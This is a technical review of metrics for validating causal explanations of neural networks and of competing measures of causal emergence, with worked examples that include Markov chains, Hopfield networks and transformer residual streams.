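In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty metrics for scoring a high-level explanation. They simulated ten systems and paired each with an accepted explanation. These included a gas with the ideal gas law, predators and prey with the standard population equations, and a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 processor with its instruction set. They also made invalid versions, for example by fixing one bit of a processor register at 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good metric had to give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and an invalid one an error of at least 0.15.

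The metrics fell into four families. Observational metrics compare outputs, functional metrics compare how outputs respond to inputs, information-theoretic metrics compare what the levels represent, and causal metrics compare the effects of interventions. Only causal metrics separated valid from invalid explanations reliably, and not all of them did. Méloux and colleagues propose a new one, the Causal Abstraction Error, which they estimate as follows:

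1. Choose some high-level variables at random, and choose a value for each.
2. Pick a low-level state at random from those that τ maps to these values.
3. With some probability, also replace the values of the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out with random ones.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result with τ, and measure how much the results differ.
5. Repeat, and average the differences.

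An explanation that leaves out a variable implies that the variable doesn't matter. Step 3 tests this, since any effect of changing the variable adds to the error. Another version of the metric starts from random low-level interventions and translates them to the higher level.

Méloux and colleagues then designed six failures that are hard to see in ordinary operation.

| Failure | What the system does | What the invalid explanation assumes |
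|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr | r has no effect |
| Backup path | y is 1 if m is 1, or if a and b differ | y = m, and a and b have no effect |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 |
| False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 |
| Unreachable states | m is always 0 or 2, and the output is 1 if m ≥ 2 | The output is 1 if m ≥ 1 |
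| Missing causal link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 |

For the false mediator, if x is 1, then m is 3 and y is 5 in both the system and the explanation. But if someone forces m to 0, y stays at 5 in the system, while the explanation predicts 0.5.

For each failure, they scored the valid and invalid explanations 100 times and tested whether the scores differed significantly. Both versions of the Causal Abstraction Error detected all six failures. Without step 3, they missed the hidden influence and the backup path. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only the false mediator and the unreachable states. It could not detect the wrong intermediate value because it checks only outputs, and the two errors in that explanation cancel out by the time they reach z. (Swaps between ordinary runs could not have exposed the unreachable states, so the benchmark presumably drew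 source values from a wider range.)

The evidence for testing omitted variables comes mostly from the two small examples designed to require such tests. In most of the ten systems, the explanation omits no variable that step 3 could change. The gene network is an exception, and the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether a logic circuit is another. For the gas, the variables are the pressure, volume and temperature that the simulator measures, so no intervention directly rearranged the particles. The ideal gas law's error of 0.023 at low density therefore shows that the law predicts pressure well, but it doesn't directly test closure, which depends on whether the arrangement of the particles matters.

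### What the benchmark implies for the closure gap

The closure gap was not among the metrics tested. The information-theoretic family consisted of:

- probing accuracy, which is how well a simple model can read the high-level variables from the low-level state
- representational similarity, which compares the patterns of similarity between states at the two levels
- two information bottleneck scores, which weigh how much a description compresses the input against how much it preserves about the output
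- complexity shift, which compares how much a small change to the input alters the compressed size of each model's output

The bottleneck scores gave high errors even to valid explanations, because they depend on details of the distribution that are unrelated to causal consistency. None of these results tests the closure gap. The benchmark also included the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but used it to compare the two models' outputs, not forecasts from microscopic and macroscopic histories. The metrics in the benchmark most similar to closure are causal metrics that check whether low-level states with the same high-level label lead to the same high-level result under intervention.

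The closure gap would still miss the six designed failures. In the last four, only the proposed explanation changes. The gap depends only on the system and the map, so it would be the same for the valid and invalid explanations. In the first two, the omitted variables stay at their resting values in ordinary operation, so a gap estimated from ordinary operating data would be zero. The gap could reveal the problem only if those variables varied naturally in the data. A small closure gap therefore supports the claim that a level predicts itself under the observed conditions, but not a particular account of the mechanism.

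### How many interventions are enough

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, though the gas needed more because its measurements vary more. The number needed depends mainly on how often the error shows up. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used transformers compiled from a program that ranks the items in a list. The invalid explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens with probability 1/n in a list of n different items. Detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5n interventions.

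If an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of the sampled interventions, the chance of missing the error in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Getting this chance below 5% takes about 3/p trials when p is small, or about 30,000 trials for an error that affects one case in 10,000. With 30 trials, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of cases is about 74%.

The fraction p depends on the sampling method. In the example with unreachable states, the explanation is wrong only when m = 1. Since m is never 1 in ordinary operation, observation alone can't reveal the mistake, but setting m to 0, 1, 2 or 3 at random reveals it a quarter of the time. Testing omitted variables can also make a wrong explanation harder to detect. In this example, the extra disturbances sometimes raised the valid explanation's error too, which made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one.

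### Maps that can make any explanation pass

Everything so far takes the map between levels as given. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, practically any neural network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by actual inputs. It assumes that there are countably many inputs, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

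If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can assign each activation vector the values the algorithm's variables should have, and assign each altered set of values an activation vector that leads to the required output. The match is then little evidence of how the network normally reaches its answer.

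Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% with untrained networks on a matching task like the one above. With untrained language models, accuracy was nearly 100% on identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. An untrained model can't do this task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. A high score therefore means little unless the same kind of map scores much lower on an untrained network.

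One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and in the language models their accuracy followed the model's actual ability more closely. Geiger and colleagues add that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. But networks don't always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a vector's length and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction, and a linear map can't separate the two. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the linear maps never lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace of a variable.

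Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that even a very complicated map shows that the network implements the algorithm, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. One should therefore test a map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it, not just on a random sample of the same kind.

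The Causal Abstraction Error doesn't remove the problem, since it also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues say that a contrived map can still pass, but that it is harder when the test uses separate sets of low-level variables, tests omitted variables and changes several variables at once.

Restricting maps to linear functions isn't enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes inputs and one that affects the output. In the paper's motivating example, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has a unit that records the subject's gender, but nothing in the model uses it.

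Suppose the gender unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and another unit is −1 for singular subjects. The model writes "are" when this second unit is positive. The activations are (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman". An interchange along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 3 to both units and gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −4), so the model writes "is", and gender appears to control the verb.

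*Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such false features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. In the gender example, ordinary sentences are enough to expose the error, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman", so gender doesn't help predict the verb.

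## Comparing closure with measures of causal emergence

Measures of causal emergence compare two levels on some quantity, usually the strength of their causal relationships, and the higher level counts as emergent if it scores better. Closure does not require a better score than the level below, and a level can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other.

### Effective information

The best-known measure comes from Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi's *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. The effective information, or EI, is the mutual information between the state set and the state that follows. If P_i is row i of the transition matrix and P̄ is the average of all the rows,

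EI = (1/n) Σ D(P_i‖P̄) = H(P̄) − average of H(P_i).

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, splits EI into determinism and degeneracy:

determinism = 1 − [average of H(P_i)] / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(P̄) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor, and 0 if all successors are equally common overall. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy, and EI is effectiveness times log₂ n, where n is the number of states. For the same effectiveness, a system with more states therefore has a higher EI. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on and off has an EI of 1 bit, and a dial that reliably sets 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits, although both have an effectiveness of 1.

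The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) defines causal emergence as the effective information (EI) of the merged chain minus the EI of the original. To set a merged state, the experimenter picks one of the original states it contains, each with equal probability.

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 stays put. The rows for the first three states each have an entropy of 1.585 bits and the row for state 4 has none, so the average is 1.189 bits. The average row is uniform, with an entropy of 2 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 leaves two states that never change, with an EI of 1 bit. Merging always lowers log₂ n (Varley and Hoel, 2021, *Emergence as the conversion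 of information*). Here it lowers log₂ n by 1 bit but also removes all 1.189 bits of noise, so EI rises by 0.189 bits.

Grouping elements can also raise EI in a system without noise. Hoel describes a network of six elements, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states lead to the same successor, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. Grouping the elements into three larger ones gives a degeneracy of zero and an EI of 3 bits.

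### A gain without closure, and closure without a gain

In the four-state example the merged level is also closed. A small change to the chain separates the two properties.

| Current state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | .3 | .3 | .3 | .1 |
| 4 | 1/30 | 1/30 | 1/30 | .9 |

The average row is still uniform, and the average row entropy is 1.423 bits, so EI is 0.577 bits. If we merge states 1, 2 and 3, the merged state moves to 4 with probability 1/30, the average of 0, 0 and 0.1. State 4 moves back with probability 0.1. The merged chain has an EI of 0.997 − 0.340 = 0.657 bits, so there is causal emergence by this measure.

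But the merged states don't have equal row sums, because the probability of moving to 4 is 0 from states 1 and 2 and 0.1 from state 3. The partition is therefore not strongly lumpable, and it has a closure gap of 0.041 bits. Merging only states 1 and 2 gives a closed partition, because their rows are identical, but its EI is only 0.606 bits. Of the 15 ways to group the four states, the one that merges 1, 2 and 3 has the highest EI, so maximizing EI selects a level that isn't closed. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can happen, and Liu and Zhang attribute it to the objective, which has no term for errors in closure.

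The three particles in the two-sided box show that a level can be closed without a gain in EI. Each of the eight lists of particle positions has three equally likely successors, and all eight lists are equally common as successors, so their EI is 3 − log₂ 3 = 1.415 bits. The number of particles on the left is strongly lumpable, but its EI is only 1.191 bits. With 40 particles, the full list has an EI of 40 − log₂ 40 = 34.7 bits, while the count has only 41 values, so its EI can't exceed 5.4 bits.

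Effective information (EI) includes information about every detail of the next state, so a description that drops many well-determined details usually loses EI. Dropping details that have no bearing on the description's own future doesn't make it less closed.

### The dispute over uniform interventions

By the data-processing inequality, merging states can't create information, yet it can increase EI. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, point out that this is possible only because EI replaces the system's own distribution with a uniform one at each level. In the example where state 4 stays put, setting the four states equally often puts the chain in the merged group three quarters of the time. With those weights, the merged state carries 0.811 bits about its successor, the same as the microscopic state. The merged chain reaches 1 bit because the experimenter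 sets the group and state 4 equally often.

This can make the gain very large. If 999 states mix uniformly among themselves and one stays put, the microscopic EI is 0.011 bits, while the merged chain still has 1 bit. In the chain that isn't lumpable, keeping the microscopic weights turns the gain into a loss. The merged state then carries 0.536 bits instead of 0.657, and the closure gap is the 0.041 bits by which this falls below the microscopic value.

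The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same objection in a 2017 blog post. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism came from a misunderstanding of the theory. Comolatti and Hoel (2022) nevertheless confirm the calculation in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*. They tried many measures of causation with several intervention distributions, and the only combination that never showed causal emergence was overall EI with the observed distribution. They conclude that EI is more conservative than the other measures.

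Hoel also defends uniform interventions on the grounds that a measure of causal strength should depend on the mechanism, not on how often the system visits each state. Randomised trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. If a switch has been on for as long as anyone has watched it, the record doesn't show what the switch does. Weighting each macroscopic state by the number of microscopic states in it would also make the measured strength of the link between a switch and a lamp depend on how many atoms they contain.

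These are good reasons to intervene, but they don't show that a merged level has any influence that the microscopic level lacks. Hoel compares a system to a communication channel and a macroscopic model to a code that uses more of the channel's capacity. That capacity is the most information the channel can carry under the best choice of inputs. The chain in which state 4 stays put has a capacity of 1 bit, but an experimenter can also reach it with the microscopic states, by setting state 4 half of the time and dividing the other half among states 1, 2 and 3. The gain in EI therefore shows that uniform microscopic interventions use less than the chain's full capacity.

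Rosas, Mediano and colleagues also object that a uniform distribution may give weight to transitions that the system never makes. The objection matters for forecasts of an undisturbed system, but someone who plans to intervene may need those transitions.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that interventions on the merged states are ambiguous. In the chain that isn't lumpable, "set the group" could mean setting state 1, after which state 4 can't come next, or state 3, after which it can. They also object that the result depends on whether we merge the states before or after running the chain. Suppose states 1 and 3 stay put and state 2 always moves to state 3. If we merge states 1 and 2 first, the chain leaves the merged state with probability 1/2 per step, so the probability that it has left after two steps is 3/4. If we run the original chain for two steps and then merge,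 the probability is 1/2, because the chain leaves only if it starts in state 2. Neither problem arises when the partition is strongly lumpable, so one way to meet both objections is to require closure before comparing EI.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025) adopts such a requirement in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. For each candidate partition, he starts a random walker in every microscopic state and compares its movements over five steps with the merged chain's predictions. Any discrepancy rules the partition out. An exact match from every starting state implies equal row sums, so only strongly lumpable partitions pass. The grouping of states 1, 2 and 3 above would fail.

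The revised theory starts from the sufficiency and necessity of a cause c for its effect e. Sufficiency is the probability of e given c, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when c doesn't occur. Determinism generalises sufficiency. Specificity, defined as 1 − degeneracy, generalises necessity. Hoel scores a level by determinism + specificity − 1. This equals the level's effectiveness, so the new score is EI divided by log₂ n.

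Dropping that factor changes which systems count as emergent. Take eight states in two blocks of four, where each state moves uniformly within its own block. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so the old measure shows no emergence, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. If we make each state more likely to stay where it is, the gain in effectiveness shrinks, and it disappears when no state moves.

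Hoel also replaces the search for a single best level with an analysis of a path of closed levels, each of which merges states of the one before. Each level's gain is the effectiveness it adds, and the gains sum to the system's causal emergence. Hoel defines emergent complexity as the entropy of the gains after dividing each by the total. It measures how widely the gains are spread over the path. In two eight-state examples, it is 1.67 bits when most of the gain comes at the last step and 2.07 bits when intermediate levels contribute more.

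The three-particle box shows how much the factor log₂ n matters. One particle crosses at every step, so the count alternates between odd and even, which makes "odd or even" a closed level too.

| | Full list | Count on the left | Odd or even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Closure gap in bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EI in bits | 1.415 | 1.191 | 1 |
| Effectiveness | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1 |

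EI ranks the full list highest. Effectiveness ranks "odd or even" highest, although that description gives almost no information about where the particles are. With 40 particles, effectiveness is 0.86 for the count, 0.87 for the full list and still 1 for "odd or even". Both measures can therefore rank the count below another level, even though most people would choose the count as their description.

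Hoel still recommends uniform interventions but no longer requires them, since gains can appear even when both levels use the observed distribution. For determinism and specificity, this happens because effectiveness is mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and merging states lowers n. In the chain where state 4 stays put, the mutual information is 0.811 bits at both levels if we keep the microscopic weights, but effectiveness rises from 0.41 at the microscopic level, where log₂ n is 2, to 0.81 at the macroscopic level, where it is 1. The revision therefore makes the result depend less on the intervention distribution and more on the decision to measure information relative to the number of states.

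Hoel argues that closure alone doesn't measure emergence, because a closed level may contribute nothing beyond the levels below it. This is right if emergence means a gain in causal strength. But the revised theory follows only one path at a time, although a system may have several incompatible ones. The number of partitions also grows too quickly to search them all in large systems.

### Emergence from singular values

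Zhang and colleagues avoid that search by measuring the transition matrix itself. Its singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is also the number of linearly independent rows. If every state leads to its own unique successor, all n singular values are 1, and one can recover the previous state from the present one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the sum of the singular values, Γ, to measure how close a system is to being reversible in this sense.

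They say that clear causal emergence occurs when the rank r is smaller than n, and give its degree as

Γ × (1/r − 1/n).

In the chain where state 4 always transitions to itself, the singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the degree is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. This calculation doesn't require choosing a partition or an intervention distribution.

When probabilities are estimated, singular values are rarely exactly zero, so one has to choose a threshold and ignore the values below it. Zhang and colleagues call emergence measured this way vague causal emergence. They added random noise to a 16-state matrix that had four non-zero singular values and a degree of emergence of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.2, four values were still above the threshold, and the degree of emergence was 0.69.

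A low rank doesn't guarantee a closed level of the same size. The chain that isn't lumpable has singular values 1, 0.87, 0 and 0, which gives a degree of clear emergence of 0.47. With only two non-zero values, two states might seem enough, but no way of sorting the four states into two groups gives a closed level. The measure can also miss closed levels. In the three-particle box, the count is closed, but all eight singular values are non-zero, so there is no clear emergence.

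Pure noise is a more serious problem. If each of four states is equally likely to lead to any of the four, the singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the degree is 0.75. This is higher than for the chain in which state 4 always leads to itself, even though pure noise has zero EI. Hoel's adaptation of the method gives pure noise a score of zero. It discards the largest singular value, which is at least 1 for every Markov chain, and compares the next largest with the average of those that remain.

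Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a measure without a partition doesn't describe the higher level it detects. They therefore add a separate procedure that groups similar rows of the transition matrix. The measure also requires this matrix, which is hard to estimate from data.

### Emergence as synergy

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues compare a whole with its parts instead of comparing two transition matrices. They rely on partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four pieces:

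I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy.

Two thermometers in the same room carry redundant information about its temperature. A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor is an example of synergy, because the position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it.

In this account, a feature V of the present state is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. The definition extends to groups of k parts. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues proved that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about the system's future. They divide this information into two kinds and illustrate them with a row of random bits and its parity.

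- In *downward causation*, a collective feature predicts an individual part. For example, the present parity determines the next value of the first bit, and the other bits are fresh coin tosses.
- In *causal decoupling*, a collective feature predicts a collective feature. For example, the next row has the same parity as the present one with probability 0.9 and is otherwise random. No bit then predicts anything, and nothing predicts any single bit, but the parity carries 0.53 bits about its own next value.

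The parity is closed in both examples, but emergence of this kind doesn't require closure. Suppose a row of three bits keeps its parity with probability 0.9 if the first bit is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1, and is otherwise random. The parity carries 0.189 bits about its next value, while each single bit carries none, so the parity is emergent. The full row carries 0.280 bits because it includes the first bit, so the closure gap is 0.091 bits. A closed level also need not be emergent in this sense. For example, the side of the box that particle 1 is on is closed but not emergent.

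Calculating every piece of the decomposition is impractical for large systems, and researchers disagree about the right formula for redundancy. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues therefore offer three quantities that need only ordinary mutual information. If V′ and X_j′ are later values of the feature and of part j,

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(X_j;V′), summing over all parts

Δ = the largest value, over parts j, of I(V;X_j′) − Σ I(X_i;X_j′), summing over all parts i

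Γ = the largest value, over parts j, of I(V;X_j′).

This Γ is unrelated to the sum of singular values. A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence, and a positive Δ is enough to establish downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, the feature is causally decoupled. For the three-particle box, the count carries 1.123 bits about its next value and each particle carries 0.027 bits, so Ψ is 1.04 bits. The count therefore passes this test of emergence, although it lowers EI.

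Rosas, Mediano and colleagues applied the criteria to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules and can form moving patterns called particles. They defined V as the types of particle present on a board of 225 cells. Ψ was 0.58 and Γ was 0.009, while the information V carried about its own future was 0.99. These values suggest that the particles are nearly decoupled from individual cells. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related measure, the sum of the two kinds of synergy, to reinforcement-learning agents and reports that this sum predicts their final reward.

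The criteria can miss emergence in several ways. Ψ measures only prediction of the feature's own future, so it is zero when the parity sets the first bit and everything else is random, although Δ is then 1 bit. The sum in Ψ also counts information shared between parts more than once, so Ψ can be negative in a system with a lot of redundancy. A negative value is therefore inconclusive. The result also depends on how we divide the system into parts. If we describe a row of bits by its parity and all the bits except the last, we lose no information, but the parity becomes a part and so doesn't count as emergent.

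### Recent work on redundancy

Sas and colleagues correct Ψ by adding back the information it subtracts too many times. For n parts, the simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information that all the parts share. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups. The method requires choosing a formula for redundancy, and Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information carried by any part in the group.

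One test used ten simulated birds, with the centre of the flock as V. When the birds didn't avoid one another and circled in a rigid formation, Ψ averaged −1.39, but the simplest correction raised it to 0.66. For real schools of ten fish, Ψ rose from −0.01 to 0.98. These results support the claim that shared information was hiding emergence. But the full correction gave the rigid flock a higher score than the looser flock that had scored highest before, so the choice of correction can change which behaviour looks most emergent.

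Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, avoid redundancy by returning to uniform interventions. If an experimenter sets every combination of parts equally often, the parts are independent of one another and so have no redundant information to count twice. The synergy is then simply

EI of the whole − sum of the EIs of the parts.

Yang and colleagues proved that this difference is never negative. They also proved that dividing one group of parts into smaller groups increases the total synergy by the synergy within that group. In the three-particle box, the whole has an EI of 1.415 bits about the next state and each particle has 0.082 bits, so the synergy is 1.170 bits.

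The calculation requires a known mechanism or a model of one. Yang and colleagues apply it to a machine-learning model that forecasts air quality, and treat the method as a way to analyse such models rather than to infer causes directly from observations. Uniform interventions can push a fitted model into conditions that were rare or absent in its training data, so the synergy may reflect how the model extrapolates more than how pollution behaves. The original dispute over the intervention distribution therefore applies here too.

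| Measure | Question | Requirements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure gap | Does the microscopic past improve forecasts of Z? | A partition, and either transition probabilities or a record of X | Errors in states that the system rarely or never visits; whether the level is useful |
| Effective information | Do uniform interventions on the merged states carry more information about what follows? | A transition matrix, a partition and uniform interventions | Failures of closure; closed levels that drop many well-determined details |
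| Causal Emergence 2.0 | How much effectiveness does each closed level add? | A transition matrix, a path of closed levels and a choice of intervention distribution | Levels off the path; nearly closed levels; how much detail the best-scoring level leaves out |
| Singular values | How much more reversible could the dynamics be without their redundant directions? | A transition matrix and, for noisy data, a threshold | Which states to merge; whether merging them gives a closed level; the difference between structure and pure noise, unless one drops the largest value |
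| Ψ, Δ and Γ | Does a feature predict more than its parts do separately? | Data, a candidate feature and a division into parts | Emergence hidden by redundancy; failures of closure |
| Corrected Ψ | Does it still do so after removing the double counting? | The same, plus a formula for redundancy | Failures of closure; how far the result depends on the formula and the order of correction |
| Decomposed effective information | How much of the causal influence comes only from parts acting together? | A known or fitted mechanism and uniform interventions on every combination of parts | Redundancy in ordinary operation; errors in a fitted model outside its data |

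## Setting up the test for features in a neural network

The Hopfield network is a convenient place to start because the overlaps between its state and the stored patterns resemble the features of a modern network, and these overlaps are provably closed even when similar patterns interfere.

### Why the overlaps are closed

For n neurons and m patterns, let x_i be the state of neuron i, p_i^μ its value in pattern μ, and z_μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ x_i the overlap with that pattern. With the connections that Rosas and colleagues use, shown in square brackets, the input to neuron j is

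h_j = Σ_i [(1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ] x_i = Σ_μ p_j^μ z_μ.

The neurons respond to their inputs independently of one another, so the overlaps fix the probability of every possible next state.

The derivation holds whether or not the patterns are orthogonal (have zero overlap with one another), though orthogonality affects how well the memory works. If the network is exactly in pattern 1 and pattern 2 resembles it, then z_2 isn't zero, and pattern 2 can push some neurons the wrong way. But this interference depends on z_2, which the description includes. Interference can break closure only if it depends on something the description leaves out.

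The overlaps also keep every distinction that matters for predicting the neurons themselves. Suppose two states give every neuron the same input, and let d_i be the difference between them at neuron i. Then Σ_μ p_j^μ (Σ_i p_i^μ d_i) = 0 for every j. If we multiply by d_j and add up over j, we get

Σ_μ (Σ_i p_i^μ d_i)² = 0.

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the two states have the same overlaps. States with different overlaps therefore give at least one neuron a different input. If a neuron's chance of turning on always rises with its input, these states also give different forecasts, and the overlaps match the causal states of the neurons one to one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* attributes this condition for a valid explanation to computational mechanics. In a network without noise, only the sign of each input matters, and the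 overlaps can contain more detail than is needed for prediction.

### Self-connections and the test with letters

Many versions of the network have no connections from a neuron to itself. The formula above gives each neuron a self-connection of m/n, so removing it changes the input to

h_j = Σ_μ p_j^μ z_μ − (m/n) x_j.

The overlaps don't generally determine x_j, so exact closure can fail. Take four neurons and the patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,+,−). The states (+,−,−,+) and (−,+,+,−) both have zero overlap with all three patterns. With self-connections, every input is zero, so from either state each neuron is independently on or off with equal probability at the next step. Without self-connections, each neuron's input is −3/4 times its own state, so it tends to flip. If a neuron with input h turns on with probability (1 + tanh h)/2, it flips with probability 0.82. The chance that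 all three overlaps are 1/2 at the next step is then 10% from the first state and 0.5% from the second.

The extra term is small when there are few patterns per neuron. Rosas sets the self-connections to zero but omits this term from the input, so the result is only approximate for that rule. Rosas also derives closure from the theorem about symmetries, using the rearrangements of neurons that never change an overlap. In the four-neuron example, the only such rearrangement leaves every neuron in place, so grouping states by symmetry merges none of them, while grouping them by overlap merges two. The direct derivation is therefore safer.

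Neither problem affects Rosas's numerical test with rotated and reflected letters on a grid of 20 by 20 neurons. The 24 patterns aren't orthogonal, so Rosas used a different learning rule, which corrects for the similarity between them and leaves the self-connections in place. The input is again a sum over patterns, but with corrected overlaps instead of ordinary ones. The two kinds of overlap determine each other, so the proof also holds exactly here.

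The test measured how well the state of each coarser level predicts that level's own state 250 steps later. It did not measure the closure gap, which would require a second forecast from all 400 neurons. The proof makes that second forecast unnecessary here. There is no such proof for a trained language model, so comparing the coarser level's forecast with the microscopic one is the main part of the test.

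### Layers or tokens as time

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token's position. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

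One option is to treat layers as time. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes the residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves over the layers. If X includes the residual stream at every position, each layer computes the next state from the present one exactly. For features that take discrete values, the microscopic forecast is then certain, and the gap at layer ℓ simplifies to

gap = H(features at layer ℓ + 1 | features up to layer ℓ).

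One of the worst sources of error in estimating a gap is a microscopic predictor that is too weak. That error doesn't arise here, because the network itself is a perfect microscopic predictor.

The same choice has two drawbacks. First, the theorems of Rosas and colleagues assume a process whose statistics stay the same, but every layer has its own weights, and *Transformer Dynamics* finds that the dynamics change from layer to layer. One should therefore measure the gap separately at each layer. Second, *Transformer Dynamics* finds that activations are highly correlated between successive layers, so almost any description will predict its own next value fairly well. The test therefore needs a baseline that predicts no change.

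The result also depends on which positions the state includes. One position is enough for an MLP alone, but not for a whole layer, because attention moves information between positions. Suppose attention copies a name from an early position to the last one. Neither the features nor the full activation at the last position can predict which name will arrive, so their forecasts are equally poor and the gap is zero. If X includes the early position, the gap is positive, because X then contains the name and the features at the last position still don't.

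The other option is to treat each token as a time step. Attention can read from every earlier position, so the full state includes the vectors at all positions so far and grows with the text. The next token also comes from outside the residual stream, since someone supplies it or a program samples it from the model's output. One can forecast the features before seeing that token, or give the token to both predictors, as Barnett and Seth do with the environment.

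*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a description whose time steps are tokens, in a case where the right answer was known. Abdullah X trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six symbols. In such a model, the hidden state moves as a Markov chain and emits a visible symbol at each step. Abdullah X then sorted the transformer's activations into four clusters, estimated the transition probabilities between clusters, and compared them with the true transition probabilities between hidden states. The table gives the average divergence between the two, so lower is better. The columns differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state.

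| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Clusters of the last four tokens | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

Compared with the untrained network, only the medium case shows a clear effect of training. Without that comparison, the easy case would have looked like the strongest evidence that training had produced a state machine. A sparse autoencoder didn't improve the recovery of the transitions.

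Abdullah X also checked the clusters for memory. In the easy case, knowing the previous cluster reduced the log loss by 0.104 nats (0.15 bits), and knowing the one before it reduced the loss by only another 0.011 nats. That supports an approximate Markov chain, but a level can lack memory and still not be closed. A swap experiment, which comes closer to testing closure, replaced an activation with one from the same cluster or a different one and measured how much the output changed. Different-cluster swaps changed the output more than same-cluster swaps did, by 0.227 in the easy case, 0.072 in the medium case and 0.002 in the hard case. If a level is closed, same-cluster swaps shouldn't change the forecast of later clusters.

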